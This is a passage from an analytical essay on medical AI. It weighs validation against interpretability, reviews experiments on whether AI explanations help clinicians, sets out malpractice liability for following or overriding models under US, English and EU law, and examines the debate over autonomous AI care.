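Models can go through the equivalent of a drug trial, as AI-supported mammography did in the Swedish MASAI trial. Some supporters of the validation view ask for at least this much. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, whom Holm quotes, want validation in many populations and proof that patients' health improves. A good accuracy score alone does not meet the standard that the comparison with drugs implies.

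A model's results also depend more on the hospital than a drug's do. Age or kidney disease can change how a patient responds to a drug, but a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs vary with local cameras, patients and record-keeping. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point to a model for diabetic retinopathy that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

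Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with testing and training data, and that explanations would not solve it. They are right that a model's explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong in a new hospital, so testing the model there would be a better safeguard.

Applying the evidence to one patient is harder. Drug trials and validation studies both produce averages, and an average can hide a group for whom the result is much worse. Suppose a tenth of patients take a certain medicine, and a model is right for only 77% of them but 97% of everyone else. The model's overall accuracy is 95%, and a doctor who knows only that figure will trust the model too much when she treats a patient who takes the medicine.

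In Ibrahim and Hudson's invented sepsis case, the 77% figure would be enough to warn the nurse if researchers had measured accuracy in patients on beta-blockers. Explanations are most useful for groups that nobody thought to measure. Even without a study of those patients, the nurse might have spotted the problem if she could see how much weight the model gave to heart rate.

Drug trials miss such groups too, but a doctor who prescribes lithium can usually watch how the patient responds and change the treatment, whereas a patient whom a model wrongly clears may simply go home. Another critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen adds that doctors know their own reasons for prescribing lithium and can withhold it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way.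 That comparison is possible if the developer recorded and published the relevant characteristic.

The comparison with drugs therefore supports using an opaque model if it has been through a comparable trial and the patients are like those in the trial. It gives much less support to using a model that has only scored well on stored data.

### Accuracy in clinicians' hands

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that London's charge of lethal prejudice could also apply to a blanket preference for the most accurate model. Patients are affected by the decisions clinicians make with a model, so what matters is how well the clinicians and the model perform together. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. This aversion is most common among experts in the task, people who have seen the algorithm make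 a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

A less accurate model could lead to slightly better decisions if clinicians follow it more often. Suppose, using invented figures, that clinicians alone are right 80% of the time, an opaque model 92% and an interpretable model 88%. Suppose also that clinicians are no better than chance at choosing when to follow a model. If they adopt the opaque model's answer in half of cases and otherwise use their own, they will be right 86% of the time. If they adopt the interpretable model's answer in 90% of cases, they will be right 87.2% of the time. The two models would tie if clinicians followed the opaque one in 60% of cases, and above that the opaque model would give better results.

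The argument therefore depends on how clinicians behave with each model, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard did not measure. Clinicians might also overcome their aversion as they gain experience with a model. The argument is much weaker for a system that acts alone, such as the one that screens for diabetic retinopathy, because no clinician is there to reject its output.

Buijsman develops the idea with experiments from outside medicine. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those using a more accurate system did worse than those using a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

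He concludes that people who care only about outcomes, as London does, should want explanations too. A good explanation could show sceptical users when a model deserves their trust and make checking quicker for complacent ones. It could also help developers correct the cause of a mistake and patients challenge the reasoning behind a decision.

Buijsman acknowledges a gap in this argument, which is that most experiments with current explanation methods have found little or no improvement in people's decisions. He thinks the methods fail to give users any real understanding, since people who see the explanations are often no better at predicting what the model will do next. He may well be right, but then his argument supports only explanations that are better than the ones hospitals can use now. Like London, he also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice,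 there is no outcome-based reason to replace it with a less accurate one.

In the meantime, Buijsman would use opaque models for earlier steps in a decision. He describes a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The clinician then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands, and can explain it without mentioning the model. This is a good arrangement for the diagnoses she makes, but it is less helpful when she misses one, because she could not explain why the system did not suggest a particular test.

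### The output as one piece of evidence

Blackman and Veerapen think many arguments for requiring explanations confuse using an opaque model with letting it make the decision, or with relying on it alone. They find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling. But a clinician who has also examined the patient and read the test results can treat the model's output as one finding among several. She can judge how much to trust the model from how it was developed and tested, much as she would judge a treatment from its trials.

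To combine the output with her other evidence, however, a doctor needs to know how much the output adds. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, or odds of one to four. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises an alarm for 90% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without it, so an alarm is 18 times as likely if the patient has sepsis. If the model relies on information unrelated to her own reasons, she should multiply her odds by 18. That gives odds of 4.5 to one, or a chance of about 82%.

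But if the alarm went off only because she had ordered a test for sepsis, it just reflects her own suspicion, and the chance of sepsis is still about 20%. Epic's original sepsis model had this weakness.

She could avoid this mistake with a list of the model's inputs, without a full explanation. Maya Krishnan, a philosopher who opposes a general requirement of interpretability, suggests that knowing which features a model considered is enough to reconcile its output with human judgment. A list of inputs is less helpful with images, because the radiologist and the model use the same scan and the list cannot show whether both relied on the same shadow.

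In that situation, it would help to know how often the model is right when the two disagree. Suppose the model answers a yes/no question correctly 95% of the time and the radiologist 90%, and they disagree in 9% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time they disagree. For the model to be five points more accurate overall, it must be right in seven of every nine disagreements and the radiologist in two. If they were equally accurate overall, each would be right in half.

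The validation view's best answer to the problem of disagreement rests on this arithmetic. If the radiologist knows nothing else about the case, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, she should follow the model. To do better, she needs a way to recognise the two cases in nine where she is right. An explanation might provide one, but so might information the model lacks.

### Must accuracy be traded for interpretability?

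The choice between accuracy and interpretability arises only if the opaque model is more accurate. When the American defence research agency DARPA announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, it assumed "an inherent tension" between the two. Rudin denies this for structured data with meaningful features, which includes much of what hospitals record.

Clinical evidence mostly supports Rudin. She and Joanna Radin cite Caruana and colleagues (2015), who returned to the pneumonia problem with a readable model that shows each risk factor's effect as a curve. It predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods they tried, and doctors could see that asthma was lowering the predicted risk and correct this. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each factor a visible weight. In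 the comparisons least prone to bias, machine learning was on average no better at distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who did not.

Neither result is conclusive. A logistic regression with 80 factors is hard to follow, and some of the machine-learning methods in the review, such as single decision trees, are readable. Buijsman cites four more studies that found no clear trade-off, but at least two concerned public policy and fraud detection.

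Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that some researchers have made deep learning models for images partly interpretable without losing much accuracy. But this does not show that an interpretable model could match the best mammography software. There is also no interpretable model that can take in a patient's whole history as free text, as a large language model can.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless they have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. Nobody can test every possible model, so a hospital would have to settle for a serious attempt to build an interpretable one. Rudin adds that the attempt may improve accuracy, because developers who can see what a model is doing can correct its mistakes, as in the asthma case.

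### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Post hoc explanations are the usual substitute for interpretability when only an opaque model is adequate. Critics cite Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. Hatherley and colleagues (2026) defend post hoc explanations, replying that an inaccurate explanation can still be useful, as simplified models are in science. Holm gives the example of the ideal gas law, which describes no real gas exactly. But scientists know when that law fails, and clinicians rarely know this about a saliency map. Holm himself says that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models.

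Experiments can test whether explanations are useful in practice.

| Experiment | Clinicians | Explanation | Accuracy compared with the model's answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, 2023 | 457 hospital clinicians | Image explanations from a biased model | 2.3 points higher, not significant |
| Senoner, 2024 | Radiologists | Saliency maps | 4.7 points higher |
| Xu, 2025 | 153 primary care physicians | Text from a language model | 8.1 points lower, not significant |
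| Spitzer, 2026 | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step text from a language model | 7.2 points higher, just significant |

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that Mia Bonta cited for her California bill. Clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Using a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image explanations reduced that loss only slightly, to 9.1 points. The explanations could have alerted clinicians that something was wrong with the model, but apparently most did not notice.

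Senoner and colleagues (2024), whom Hatherley and colleagues cite in their defence, had a better result with radiologists looking for lung lesions. Those who saw saliency maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Someone reviewing an accurate model needs to do both, or her overrides will introduce more errors than they correct.

The two tasks may explain the difference. A map that marks a possible lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and she can check the spot in seconds. When a patient is struggling to breathe, a highlighted patch of lung does not show whether the cause is infection or fluid from a failing heart. Consistent with this, Buijsman cites two experiments outside medicine in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced over-reliance.

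#### Written explanations from language models

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations supporting a diagnosis. The preprint became a Nature Medicine paper in August 2026. Each of the 153 physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the model's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

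Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. Seeing only the AI's prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points, more than tripling it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a 17.7% improvement with written explanations and says the difference between the two improvements was not statistically significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* correctly reports that clinicians "performed best" with the prediction alone, but the gap could be due to chance, so the study does not show that explanations harmed their accuracy.

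Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient when the model was wrong, but people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. The bigger problem was their poor use of correct predictions. Across all four displays, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases with AI, while the model was right in about 79%, so they would have done far better by copying its answer every time.

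In a separate experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When the model was right, seeing its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding a written explanation increased the gain to 13.4. When the model was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. The explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether or not it was right.

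*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for written explanations. Radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a standard answer.

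Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but the effect was probably smaller than the 7.2 points suggest. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave the standard answer, so radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. That difference could account for up to five of the points. The advantage was also not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience. The standard answers averaged 63 words and could include brief reasons, so the experiment mainly compared long explanations with short ones.

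Showing radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses, each with reasons, did not help. Those who saw the list scored 9.7 points lower than those who saw step-by-step reasoning, though GPT-4's first choice was also right less often in the list format.

#### Explanations and confidence

Explanations can also change how sure people feel. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated their trust in an opaque system at 7.3 on average and in a system with explanations at 8.8. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Higher trust is good only if it is warranted. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) became more confident after reading explanations but no more accurate than they had been with the prediction alone.

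The physicians in the skin study did better in this respect. DHInsights reports that with written explanations, their confidence better reflected whether they were right. That could help patients even if accuracy stays the same, because a doctor who is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a specialist.

In Xu's experiments, physicians and lay people both did worse on cases the model got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. Hatherley and colleagues recommend having clinicians commit to a judgment first, as one way to reduce the over-reliance that explanations can cause. A hospital can do this even with a model nobody can explain, though it takes time that an emergency may not allow.

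## Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides a model?

A patient harmed after a clinician followed or overrode a model can usually sue the clinician or her employer for negligence. In some countries the patient can also sue the model's maker without proving that anyone was careless. Courts have decided hardly any cases about medical AI, so lawyers reason from general principles, and researchers have tested hypothetical cases on mock jurors. The principles mostly protect a clinician who gives conventional care, but mock jurors are less forgiving if she gave it against a model's advice.

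### Negligence in three steps

Under both American and German law, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the woman in Henderson had died after Adam Hart refused to start the fluids. Hart was treating her, so he owed her a duty of care. Whether he breached it would depend on what a competent nurse would have done after seeing her dialysis catheter. Her family would also have to prove that the fluids would probably have saved her, which would be difficult if she did not have sepsis or if the fluids would have backed up into her lungs.

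A clinician can follow or reject a model's output, and the output can be right or wrong. If she follows a right one or rejects a wrong one, the patient normally has no injury to sue over. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) works through the possibilities under American law and concludes that liability currently depends on whether the treatment was standard, whatever the model recommended. The last column of the table shows how this rule could change.

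| What happened | If ordinary clinical practice is the standard | If relying on the model is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right output | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Rejected a wrong output | No injury, so no liability | No injury, so no liability |
| Followed a wrong output | Protected if the treatment was standard, exposed if it was not | Usually protected, unless the mistake was obvious |
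| Rejected a right output | Protected if the treatment was standard, exposed if it was not | Exposed, unless she can justify the override |

Under the middle column, a doctor has little legal reason to accept unconventional advice, even from an excellent model. In a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues warned that doctors may therefore reject better recommendations, sometimes harming the patient.

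The distinction between standard and unconventional treatment is less useful when a radiologist misses something on a scan, because the question is then whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. A patient's lawyer can point out that the model detected it, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of the breast screening studies described earlier, radiologists saw little or nothing at most of the places where a model had correctly marked a future cancer.

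American hospitals are also generally liable for the negligence of their employees, including most nurses. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, but a patient may still have a claim against the hospital if it presented them as its own staff.

### If relying on the model becomes the standard

The standard of care changes as medicine changes. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, predicted that doctors would be able to defend a departure from usual care by pointing to AI advice well before they became liable for rejecting it. One reason is that American courts often protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession. Once enough good doctors rely on a model, others can safely join them, and those who keep to the older method may become a protected minority.

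Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), doubt that the law would protect the older method for long. They think the minority defence would generally not cover doctors who refuse to adopt a demonstrably better technology. A growing number of American states judge doctors by what is reasonable instead of what is customary, and in those states going without a clearly superior diagnostic system would be unreasonable unless it was very expensive. Cost is unlikely to be much of an excuse, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer anywhere. Even MRI scanners, at up to $3 million each, became standard for many conditions once hospitals could spread the price over many patients.

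After that, Froomkin and colleagues argue, a physician who overrides the machine takes "a terrible malpractice risk". They compare her to a pilot who switches off the autopilot in a crisis, an act from which an American court may infer negligence. Following the model would still not be a complete defence, since a doctor who acted on a ludicrous diagnosis would be negligent whatever the standard. If the model was opaque, she could do little in court to explain its answer beyond citing its track record.

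An override also leaves evidence, since the model's answer may well be in the patient's record. If nobody consulted a model, the patient has to prove what it would have answered, and Froomkin and colleagues note that this could require a perfect snapshot of the data it would have used that day.

This argument assumes that the model is demonstrably better, and a higher score on written cases probably would not prove that to a court. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz argues that statistical superiority alone would not create a duty to rely on AI. She says the duty arises only where an institution has endorsed the system and the system is transparent enough for doctors to make an informed judgment about the patient. On this view, a hospital could not create a duty to follow an unexplained score just by showing that the model beat the doctors' average. But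 a patient harmed because a doctor ignored such a score would have a weaker claim, even if the score was correct and had been very likely to be correct.

### How mock jurors judge overrides

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read one version of a case in which a hospital's AI system advised on a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

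Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings mean the doctor seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to be liable.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
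|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Gave the non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, an obvious slip, and its other statistics imply about 6.1.)

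The first two rows are the most troubling for a clinician who trusts her own judgment. In both, the doctor gives the standard dose and the patient suffers, but all three lay groups thought the doctor less reasonable if the AI had advised something else. The German physicians' ratings differed in the same direction, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Under legal theory, standard care should protect the doctor equally in both cases.

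Both research teams are more optimistic, concluding that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. That is fair when the AI gives unconventional advice, because accepting and rejecting it earned similar ratings, except that Americans in 2020 slightly favoured accepting it. The pressure to agree was much stronger when the AI recommended standard care. Rejecting that advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.9 points among Americans in 2020 and by 0.7 points in 2023. The pattern recurred in Tacconelli and colleagues' American results, which they present as a successful replication, but the penalty was less than half as large. Attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

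A real trial would also differ from the experiment in important ways. Each side would call expert witnesses, and one of them would surely explain to the jury the significance of giving five times the usual dose of a cancer drug. The participants did not deliberate, and they rated reasonableness on a scale instead of reaching a verdict.

#### Radiologists who disagreed with AI

Experiments in radiology have examined liability more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 lay participants considered two cases. In the first, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the second, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups, telling one nothing about AI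 and giving the other four different information about it.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had also judged the scan normal than if it had disagreed with her. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the study, told Brown University that radiologists who miss an abnormality could be worse off if they used AI than if they did not.

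Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. That makes sense, because a lawsuit concerns only the one alarm the radiologist wrongly dismissed. Most of a screening model's alarms may be false, and radiologists are right to dismiss those, but jurors won't hear about them unless someone presents the figures.

The team's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether the order of work affects how jurors assign blame. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants. All of them considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group was told that the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged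 it, while the other was told that she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist who had read the scan twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same.

Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is also a way to reduce over-reliance, so the legal incentive and the clinical advice agree. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would protect a radiologist from liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. Reading twice also takes more time, which many hospitals hope AI will save.

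#### The incentive to defer

If real jurors behave like these ones, a radiologist who wants to avoid blame should agree with the model whether it flags a scan or clears it. Deferring to every alarm would mean further tests for many healthy people. When the model clears a scan, agreeing gives her some protection if the model is wrong, so she has less reason to search hard for what it missed. When the British readers in the eye-tracking study could see the AI's prompts, they already found far fewer of the cancers it had missed.

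More deference to the model would be good for patients if most overrides were mistakes, as they may well be when the model is very accurate. But fear of a lawsuit discourages good overrides along with bad ones. Hart's override would probably be among the easier ones to defend, since he could point to a catheter that any juror would understand. A radiologist who overrides the model because a shadow looks harmless has much less to show a jury.

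### The British debate over the "liability sink"

In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. She should therefore be able to defend either following a model or overriding it, at least while doctors disagree about how to use AI.

In a 2026 paper quoted in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), Medical Protection, which defends doctors and other health professionals, argues that clinicians could face a negligence claim if they reject a sound output, and may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for damages, if they follow a bad one. They would carry this risk with little control over the system and perhaps only a limited understanding of how it works. Medical Protection has an obvious interest here, and the mock-juror results strongly support only its claim about rejecting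 sound outputs. State-backed schemes pay most compensation for NHS care, so many doctors would have more to fear from an investigation than from damages.

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim from the producer without proving negligence. Medical Protection says that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, so a patient injured by a faulty model would have to prove negligence. Phillips thinks the law is not entirely settled, and the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review it.

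The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues non-binding statements on how English private law applies to new technology, published a consultation draft on AI harms earlier in 2026 and planned a final statement for July. According to Phillips, the draft takes much the same view of software as Medical Protection. AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge, would come under the Act, but AI sold on its own generally would not. An AI system built into a scanner could therefore expose its producer to stricter liability than the same system sold separately.

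The taskforce sees an advantage in negligence law because a court can examine the conduct of everyone involved. Phillips gives the example of a hospital's procurement team, which surely owes the patient and the doctor some duty to assess a tool before buying it and to monitor it afterwards. A court could also blame a manufacturer whose claims about accuracy were false. But this flexibility makes the result hard to predict, and without decided cases a doctor cannot know what a court would expect of her. Courts take professional guidance into account, but British guidance contains little about when to trust a model's output.

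### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software and AI systems as products, even when they run in the cloud. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A patient who claims against the manufacturer must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A hospital that develops a model for its own use could count as the manufacturer.

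A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong output is not necessarily a defect, since nobody can expect a screening model to find every cancer. However, if a product's very purpose is to prevent harm, the court must take into account any failure to do so, which could help a patient whose sepsis a warning system missed.

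Proving a defect in an opaque model would often be impossible without help, so the Directive makes it easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. These could include the AI Act's oversight requirements, if they ever apply to medical devices.
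- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

In Ibrahim and Hudson's invented sepsis case, the supplier refuses to tell investigators how its triage model works. If the patient had been treated in the EU and the new rules covered the model, the supplier could lose the case for refusing. A court can protect trade secrets during the proceedings, but secrecy does not justify withholding the evidence altogether.

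The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a clinician should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. National law also still governs claims against clinicians, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI.

The Directive spreads the cost of wrongly following a model but not the cost of wrongly overriding one, which is awkward for oversight. A patient harmed because a clinician followed a defective model can now sue a second, often wealthier party. If the clinician wrongly rejected a correct output, the model usually had no defect, so the patient can sue only the clinician or the hospital.

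The new rules will also reach patients gradually. Models on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old law, which does not mention software, unless their makers later modify them substantially. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date. If a country is late, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a patient generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

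### Protecting clinicians who override

A clinician who overrides a model can be punished by her employer or sued by her patient, and a law against one does not prevent the other. California's vetoed AB 2575 would have banned employers from retaliating against staff solely for overriding a model. According to a fact sheet quoted by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, Assembly Member Liz Ortega's office also thought health workers should not be liable for AI errors when they use professional judgment to follow or override a model.

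The April text did not go that far. Developers and hospitals could still have presented evidence that a clinician shared the blame for failing to override their system. A patient could also have sued a clinician whose override fell below the standard of care. The bill would therefore have given nurses more protection from their employers than from lawsuits.

Froomkin and colleagues consider a malpractice rule that would require doctors to consult the model once it became the standard of care, but would treat overruling it as malpractice only if doing so was grossly negligent. Failing to overrule it when necessary would still be grounds for a lawsuit. They also consider keeping the model's diagnosis out of evidence, but think jurors would soon expect to hear it.

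They raise the main objection themselves, that doctors would feel freer to override correct diagnoses and some patients would be worse off. As calculated earlier, when a model is very accurate, overriding even a few per cent of its right answers can introduce more errors than the clinician corrects.

Froomkin and colleagues prefer to define the standard of care as a model plus meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win a case just by showing that the doctor had departed from the model, though the doctor would still have to justify her decision in the ordinary way. This should produce fewer careless overrides than near-immunity would. It would also cost more, because hospitals would have to pay for both the doctor and the model, and some patients might not be able to afford the care. "Meaningful" is vague, and the proposal would leave courts to define it case by case, so doctors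 in the first few cases would not know in advance what review was sufficient.

Liability could also shift from the individual clinician to the hospital. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, if they have access to the information they need. They argue that models perform so differently from place to place that existing doctrines give nobody the right incentives. The hospital is also the party that can test a model on local patients, choose the alert threshold and check whether its clinicians' overrides turn out to be right. But a hospital that pays for every bad override may discourage all of them, so its nurses and doctors would still need protection from retaliation.

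## When should human authority prevail over greater accuracy?

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which predicts that AI will soon give better care alone than with a doctor supervising it. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the investor Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs a health company. They argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

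If they are right, giving clinicians the final say will harm some patients. Anyone who still defends that authority needs a reason that outweighs the harm.

### The JAMA essay and its critics

Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal heads Curai Health, an online primary care provider, according to Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). Vinod has also invested in Curai. Both men could profit if regulators let AI treat patients alone. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacks the journal for publishing their essay. Their financial interest is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, but it does not make that evidence wrong. The AMA, which rejects the essay's conclusion, has its own interest in physicians' authority.

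Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the main studies. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's conversational system AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, though the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial that did involve real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care.

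Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few studies found doctors equal or better. They base their claim that supervision does damage on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, which is weaker than finding that they did worse.

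Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to catch one. The arithmetic supports him, since doctors would have to be 999 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to catch as many errors as they introduced. But o3 scored 60% on hard cases, far below 99.9%.

John Whyte of the AMA told Axios that he doubts people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. But many patients would presumably want whichever was more likely to spot a heart attack, the model or a doctor. His stronger objections, reported in TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, are that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the thesis. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years.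 This fairly defends a forecast, but a hospital can't use it to decide who should treat patients today.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* draws on medicine's experience with quality improvement. Hospitals have long measured processes, such as whether doctors order the recommended tests, hoping that better processes would make patients healthier, but sometimes they did not. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI tool improved the diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded but did not reduce treatment failures. Most of the essay's evidence also concerns processes.

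Ranji's argument shows that Emanuel and colleagues have not proved their case, but it does not support human authority either. The Kenyan clinicians had the AI's help and still made the decisions themselves, and their patients did no better on the main measure. Anyone who wants doctors to review AI's decisions also needs evidence that the review makes patients healthier.

Emanuel and colleagues can also point to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017. But chess players see the whole board and agree on what counts as winning. In medicine, a clinician may know something the model does not, and two patients with the same disease may want different things.

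### What the clinician knows and the model does not

In Henderson, Adam Hart refused to give fluids because he saw a dialysis catheter. The model in Brodeur's study of emergency patients read only text. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes that clinicians also use images, sounds and patients' behaviour. Adam Rodman, one of the study's researchers, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

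One objection is that a model can collect the missing information itself. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco and a critic of the essay, expects AI to learn this eventually but disputes that it can do so now. He cites Bean (2026), an Oxford study in which a model diagnosed much less accurately when lay people described a case to it than when it received a written summary.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to Wachter in his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). The people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become "a bad headache". They say a real patient would have told the AI how bad it was. They may be right, but real patients also leave things out because they don't know what matters, which was Wachter's point.

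Their better evidence is Zeltzer's study of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, then a physician who could see its advice saw the patient. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the limits of what appears to be the same study: the complaints were simple, mainly respiratory or urinary, and in 21% of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. Those patients still need someone to treat them. A doctor in an online visit also cannot feel an abdomen or notice a catheter under a shirt, so the setting removed much of what a doctor might have added.

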